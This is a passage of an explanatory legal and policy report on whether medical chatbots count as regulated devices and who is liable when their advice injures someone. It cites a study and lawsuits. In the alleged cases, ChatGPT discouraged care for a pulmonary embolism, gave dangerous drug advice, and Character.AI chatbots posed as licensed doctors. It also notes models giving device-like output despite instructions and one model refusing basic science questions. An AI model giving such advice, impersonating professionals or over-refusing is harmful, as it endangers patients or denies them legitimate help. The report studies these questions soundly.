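Software that gives a diagnosis directly to a patient belongs in class III if the disease could kill or severely harm someone without urgent treatment. It belongs in class IIb for other serious diseases and in class IIa for the rest. Software that gives a health professional information for making the diagnosis is generally one class lower.

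The Australian rules follow similar reasoning to the US exemption, since a professional can catch some of the software's mistakes. But in Australia, a professional's involvement lowers the software's risk class instead of removing it from regulation. As elsewhere, the rules apply only if the maker intends the software for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot can still fall outside them.

### Should general chatbots count as devices?

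*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether general models behave like regulated software. Two popular models readily produced output resembling that of a decision-support device across a range of scenarios. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* describes the study as a simulation of how a clinician might use the models. The models produced such output even when told not to, most often in simulated emergencies.

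Emergencies understandably caused the most trouble. The US exemption favors software that gives a professional information to consider, but someone facing a cardiac arrest needs a direct instruction. A model that stayed within the exemption might be less useful when someone has to act quickly.

The study doesn't show that the models were legally devices. An earlier version, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), described their output as "in violation of FDA's requirements", but that phrase isn't in the published abstract. The milder wording is more accurate, because device law depends mainly on what a maker intends, and the researchers deliberately tried to induce the output. They suggest a need for regulation if such models are formally deployed for clinical use, which is different from a person asking ChatGPT about a headache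 at home.

Still, the study shows that a maker's statement of purpose may reveal little about what a model does. The review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar conflict, in which the public increasingly uses general models for clinical decisions despite disclaimers against doing so. The reviewers also see researchers beginning to treat chatbots less like health textbooks and more like tools that may influence such decisions.

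The argument against regulating general chatbots as devices is mostly practical. Device law works best when a maker can name a product's uses and test each one. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) explain in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* that language models are trained on varied data that isn't specific to medicine. People can ask them about any disease in dozens of languages, and companies update them often. If each update needed a new assessment, a chatbot might be out of date before it was approved.

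A company could avoid this regulatory burden by making its chatbot refuse medical questions, but it is hard to make a chatbot refuse only the questions it should. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused basic science questions. A strict rule could also stop a chatbot from giving information found in any encyclopedia, such as what a heart attack is.

It is less clear how much people would lose if chatbots stopped assessing symptoms. The Oxford trial suggests that people with common illnesses and access to the NHS website would lose little. People with a rare disease, or without a good public health website, might lose more.

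A narrower rule would exempt general information and apply device law to products that a company builds or promotes for assessing an individual's symptoms, regardless of any disclaimer. It could cover ChatGPT Health but probably not ordinary ChatGPT, which is a drawback because people could ask either one the same question and get much the same answer. Covering both would require a test based on what a chatbot does and how many people rely on it, which is closer to what the UK workshop's participants wanted.

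Regulation as a medical device would at least require makers to consider who uses their product. Under EU safety and performance requirements, a device for laypeople must work properly given the skills and means they have, and the MDCG's 2019 guidance refers makers of software for laypeople to these requirements. The maker of a self-diagnosis chatbot would therefore need evidence from people without medical training.

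## Who is liable when the advice is wrong?

No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI company must pay when its chatbot's medical advice injures someone. Patients and families have sued OpenAI in California, and new EU rules that treat software as a product start to apply in December 2026. Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device doesn't determine who is liable, because an injured user has to bring a separate claim for compensation.

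Suppose a 58-year-old man has a heart attack one evening. He tells a chatbot that his chest feels tight and his left arm aches, but he doesn't mention that he is sweating. The chatbot suggests a strained muscle and advises rest. He goes to bed, calls an ambulance nine hours later and survives with permanent damage to his heart.

### What he must prove in negligence

A negligence claim is about carelessness. The patient would have to prove four things, and the company could contest each of them.

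| Element | What the patient must show | What the company might answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The company had to take reasonable care to protect users like him | It offered general information and was never his doctor |
| Breach | It took less care than a reasonable company would | Every tool makes some mistakes, and he left out a symptom |
| Causation | With proper care, he would have avoided the injury | He might have stayed in bed anyway, or reached the hospital too late |
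| Damage | He suffered an injury that the law compensates | The injury is less serious than he claims |

Duty may be the easiest disputed point to establish. OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask it health questions, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee injuries from wrong health advice. But the court in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, has not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

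Breach is harder to prove, because even a careful company's chatbot would sometimes be wrong. The patient would need evidence about how the company built and tested the chatbot. For example, the company might have released it even though internal tests showed that it often missed heart attacks. In the United States, the patient could usually get records of such tests only after filing a suit.

### What would have happened otherwise?

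To prove causation, the patient has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had been careful. The comparison depends on what the company did wrong. If it should never have offered medical advice, the comparison is with what the patient would have done without the chatbot. The company could then cite the Oxford trial, in which people without a chatbot chose the right triage level about as often as chatbot users did. But if the company should have made its chatbot ask about other symptoms, the comparison is with a chatbot that does so, and the trial's control group is irrelevant.

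The patient would then have to show that he would have mentioned the sweating if the chatbot had asked, and gone to the hospital if it had told him to. The saved conversation could help him. If he had typed "should I call an ambulance?", for example, he was probably willing to call one.

Even then, the hospital might not have been able to prevent the damage. Courts in California and England generally require proof that earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented it. The patient can recover his full loss if doctors testify that earlier treatment would have saved 60 of 100 such patients from injury, but he gets nothing if they say 40, even though the delay took away a real chance of avoiding injury. Some US states compensate patients in malpractice cases for the lost chance itself.

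The company would also blame him for leaving out the sweating and going to bed. Neither fact necessarily defeats his claim. Users often leave out symptoms, so a company should expect it, and he went to bed because the chatbot advised rest. But a jury could still find him partly at fault. In California, that would reduce his compensation. If his losses were $1 million and the jury put 30% of the blame on him, he would receive $700,000. In a few other states, any fault by him could defeat a negligence claim.

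### Is a chatbot a product?

In a product liability claim, the patient would have to prove that the company supplied a product, that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. He wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless, a rule lawyers call strict liability.

George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists product defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is usually a flaw in one item, such as a crack in a bottle. That hardly fits a chatbot that serves millions of people with the same model, so the patient would probably argue that its design or warnings were defective.

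A design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The Raine family makes this argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts also accept proof that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, and a practical, safer alternative is good evidence of that. Google's study of Fitbit users might provide such evidence, since the chatbots that interviewed users were more accurate than those that didn't.

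All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. US courts have typically treated software as a service, and strict liability doesn't cover services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review. In May 2026, Google told a California court that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

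The best-known ruling on this question came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in it. Lawyers describe the ruling differently, with the National Law Review reporting that the judge found the chatbot to be a product and Mondaq reporting that the question remained open. The case later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was defective.

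The distinction complicates the heart patient's case, because a sentence advising rest harmed him. The company would call that sentence expression. His lawyers would argue that the chatbot was defectively designed because it could reassure someone with chest pain without first asking about other signs of a heart attack.

If he lost that argument, he could still sue for negligence. The service label would defeat only the product claims, although the National Law Review calls it "dispositive", meaning that it would decide the case. Futurism also wrongly says that people can't sue over a service for negligence. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. So a software company can lose a negligence case even while courts disagree about what counts as a product.

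### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law from 1996, protects internet companies from liability for content that other people create. If the patient had used a search engine and clicked on a website with bad advice, Section 230 would probably have protected the search company.

A chatbot writes its own answers, and the law doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content at issue. The company behind the chatbot seems to fit that description, since no person wrote the answers. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* also gives the companies' likely counterargument, that a chatbot works more like a search engine or a summarizer and draws on existing information.

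That answer is stronger for some products than others. An AI summary that repeats a dangerous sentence from a website is fairly similar to an ordinary search result, but a chatbot that responds to one man's description of his chest pain by advising him to rest has produced advice that no website gave.

### The suits over medical advice

Most of the suits filed against OpenAI in 2025 concerned suicide or delusions rather than physical illness. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, but it doesn't mean the claims are sound. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports another early procedural ruling, in which a federal judge let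 a case go ahead because a similar state case might not resolve it.

Lawsuits over medical advice came next, in 2026. The last column gives the plaintiffs' allegations. OpenAI may dispute them, and no court appears to have tested them at trial.

| Reported | Who was harmed | What the plaintiffs allege |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose | ChatGPT advised him to take a dangerous combination of drugs |
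| July 2026 | Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor who survived blood clots in both lungs | ChatGPT told him to rest and discouraged him from seeking care |
| September 2026 | A man who had a mental health crisis | ChatGPT gave him unlicensed advice on treatment |
| October 2026 | A woman with epilepsy, who died | ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers the Nelson case, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers the September case, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers the epilepsy case.

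The Winters case is the closest to the heart attack example. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed Winters with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It also alleges that GPT-4o advised him to stay in his recliner and not to consider his dizzy spells serious until he had had at least eight to ten more. On July 13, 2025, he allegedly asked about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to the hospital, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Hours later he called 911 with a massive pulmonary embolism, in which clots block the lung's arteries.

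Winters's lawyers make two claims about causation. The first is that the advice to rest caused the clots, and they allege that his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. The second is that ChatGPT failed to recognize clots he already had. Their press release, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, quotes him as saying that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. Both claims could be true, but if the symptoms began before he started resting, the rest can't have caused the first clots. The dates in his medical records and chat history will therefore matter a great deal.

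Winters and his lawyers also cite research in which ChatGPT products missed emergencies, and Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* repeats the claim that ChatGPT Health missed over half of acute cases. That figure has little bearing on Winters's injury, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after he fell ill.

The lawyers' claim that a safer design was possible is more relevant. They allege that OpenAI could already make ChatGPT end conversations automatically, and did so for copyright requests but not for medical emergencies. They want the court to order this cutoff for medical emergencies and to require ChatGPT to always refuse to diagnose or recommend treatment. But cutting off someone with chest pain would help only if the last message told them to call an ambulance. Refusing to discuss symptoms at all could also leave some people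 without a warning they needed.

### How OpenAI has defended itself

OpenAI has publicly responded to Winters by saying that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). In the Nelson case, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg Law that the conversations used an earlier version that is no longer available.

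Withdrawing a version doesn't remove liability for injuries it already caused. In California, plaintiffs generally can't use later safety improvements as evidence of negligence, because courts don't want to discourage companies from making them. But plaintiffs can use such improvements in strict liability claims, which gives them another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI has contested causation in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company pointed to the teenager's earlier suicidal thoughts and to more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed him to seek help. In a heart attack case, a company could similarly point to years of smoking or to an earlier message advising the patient to see a doctor. Neither would necessarily defeat the claim, because a smoker can still suffer extra damage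 from a nine-hour delay, and general advice to see a doctor is of limited use if the chatbot later tells the patient his chest pain is a strained muscle.

### Laws against posing as a doctor

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 489, has banned AI systems from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed human professional. The law covers a product's advertising and what the product does, so a company could break it if its chatbot introduced itself as "Dr. Lee". The state's licensing boards can enforce it.

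AB 489 wouldn't obviously help the heart patient, because it regulates whether chatbots present themselves as doctors, not the quality of their advice.

Winters's lawyers use AB 489 and an older ban on practicing medicine without a license to support the negligence claim. Under a California rule, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury they suffered, and the violation caused that injury. If the presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it took proper care.

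Winters, however, fell ill in July 2025, almost six months before AB 489 took effect, so a violation of that law by OpenAI probably could not have caused his injury. The older ban was in force, but a court would have to accept that a company practices medicine when its software discusses a user's symptoms.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots claimed to be licensed medical professionals and that one invented a license number, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. This case is simpler because a false license number is easy to recognize as deception, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone followed bad advice. The firm also lists new laws in Delaware and Tennessee that could affect AI tools in health care.

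### The new EU directive

EU law is clearer about whether software is a product. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, even if people only use it over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Older versions remain under the old rules, but a substantial update can count as a new product. Companies update their chatbots so often that courts may have to decide which updates are substantial.

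The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Device classification therefore also affects liability, because a company that wrongly treated its chatbot as exempt from medical device rules could be more likely to lose in court.

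If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. This rule would help him explain why a model with billions of parameters gave bad advice. It would help him less in showing that he would have called an ambulance with better advice, because that isn't a technical question.

The company's best argument may be that the directive covers software but not information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it had a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

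A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information, like advice printed in a newspaper. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the software works out what to advise each user. That argument would be strongest against a symptom checker sold for triage, because its purpose is to choose the right level of care. It is less clear how a court would treat a general chatbot.

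Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may not fully benefit until the national law is in place.

The European Commission also tried to make negligence claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts sometimes presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law.

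### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but chatbots that people use through a website may not count as goods. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the act in 2025, partly because of digital products and AI.

The patient would probably rely on negligence, and a 2018 Supreme Court decision would help him. The case concerned Michael Darnley, who went to a London emergency department with a head injury in 2010. A receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage.

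The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable because it had a duty not to give patients misleading information about waiting times, and Darnley's decision to leave was a foreseeable result of what the receptionist told him. Someone who goes to bed because a chatbot advised rest has made a similar decision. But Darnley was already a hospital patient, and hospitals have long owed patients a duty of care. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot company owes its users such a duty.

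### Do disclaimers protect the company?

Terms of use can't simply remove liability for this kind of injury. In the UK, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The new EU directive also stops companies from excluding liability by contract. US law varies by state, but in 1963 California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had given up the right to sue for negligence.

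A disclaimer can still matter as a warning, because a jury might put more of the blame on a patient who ignored a clear one. Winters's lawyers describe the label on his version of ChatGPT as small and meager. It said that the chatbot could make mistakes and that users should check important information. It didn't say that the chatbot may mistake a heart attack for a strained muscle, and someone with chest pain at home has no quick way to check.

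OpenAI has relied on warnings in court before, when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation because ChatGPT had invented accusations against him (Ballard Spahr, 2024). OpenAI argued that its terms of use described ChatGPT as "not fully reliable" and told users to take care, especially when the stakes were high. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of such warnings. But defamation depends on whether a reader would take a statement as fact, which an injured patient doesn't have to prove. A warning about high-stakes use may even show that the company knew of the danger.

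Warnings within the answers themselves have almost disappeared. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou reported that 0.97% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2025, down from 26.3% in 2022. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT gave him fewer disclaimers as his conversations with it grew longer. A company might reasonably drop disclaimers that users ignore, but it would then find it harder to argue that it had warned them.

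But better warnings may not lead to better decisions. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards were either general or specific to health, and some also explained why the risks arise. Everyone then went through the same five scripted health conversations and answered questions about trust.

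The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and health-specific cards lowered it further. On average, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence was higher among people who knew more about AI and lower among those who didn't enjoy analytical thinking.

Confidence is also a poor measure of judgment, and the experiment didn't test whether participants chose the right care. It can't show the effect of the standard disclaimer either, because every group had one. Participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card, but someone with chest pain might not spend that long.

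A general loss of trust might lead the heart patient to ignore bad advice to rest, but also good advice to call an ambulance. A warning tied to the symptom, such as "chest pain can be a heart attack, so call an ambulance", would be more useful because it tells him what to do.

### When a doctor or hospital offers the tool

The patient's claim would be more straightforward if his doctor had given him the same advice by phone. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, and a court would compare the advice with what a competent doctor would have said. A competent doctor would ask a 58-year-old with chest tightness about other symptoms, so the patient's failure to mention the sweating would matter less. But it would be just as hard to prove that the advice caused the harm, and California limits compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases but not in ordinary product cases.

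A clinic that offers a chatbot takes on some of this responsibility. ArentFox Schiff warns that doctors who approve an AI assessment without using their own judgment may be negligent, and that institutions have a duty to supervise the tools they authorize. It advises providers to tell patients about a tool's limits and to have a way to alert a clinician to serious symptoms. It also recommends contracts that require the tool's maker to cover the cost of its errors. Patients can still sue the hospital when such a contract is in place.

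Suppose the heart patient used a chatbot on his hospital's website. In England, he could argue that the chatbot was doing the job of the receptionist in Darnley's case, so the hospital had to make sure it didn't mislead him. He wouldn't need to prove that the chatbot was a product or practiced medicine. A hospital that carefully supervises its chatbot may therefore face a clearer risk of liability than a company that lets millions of people use one without supervision. That could discourage hospitals from offering the safer option.
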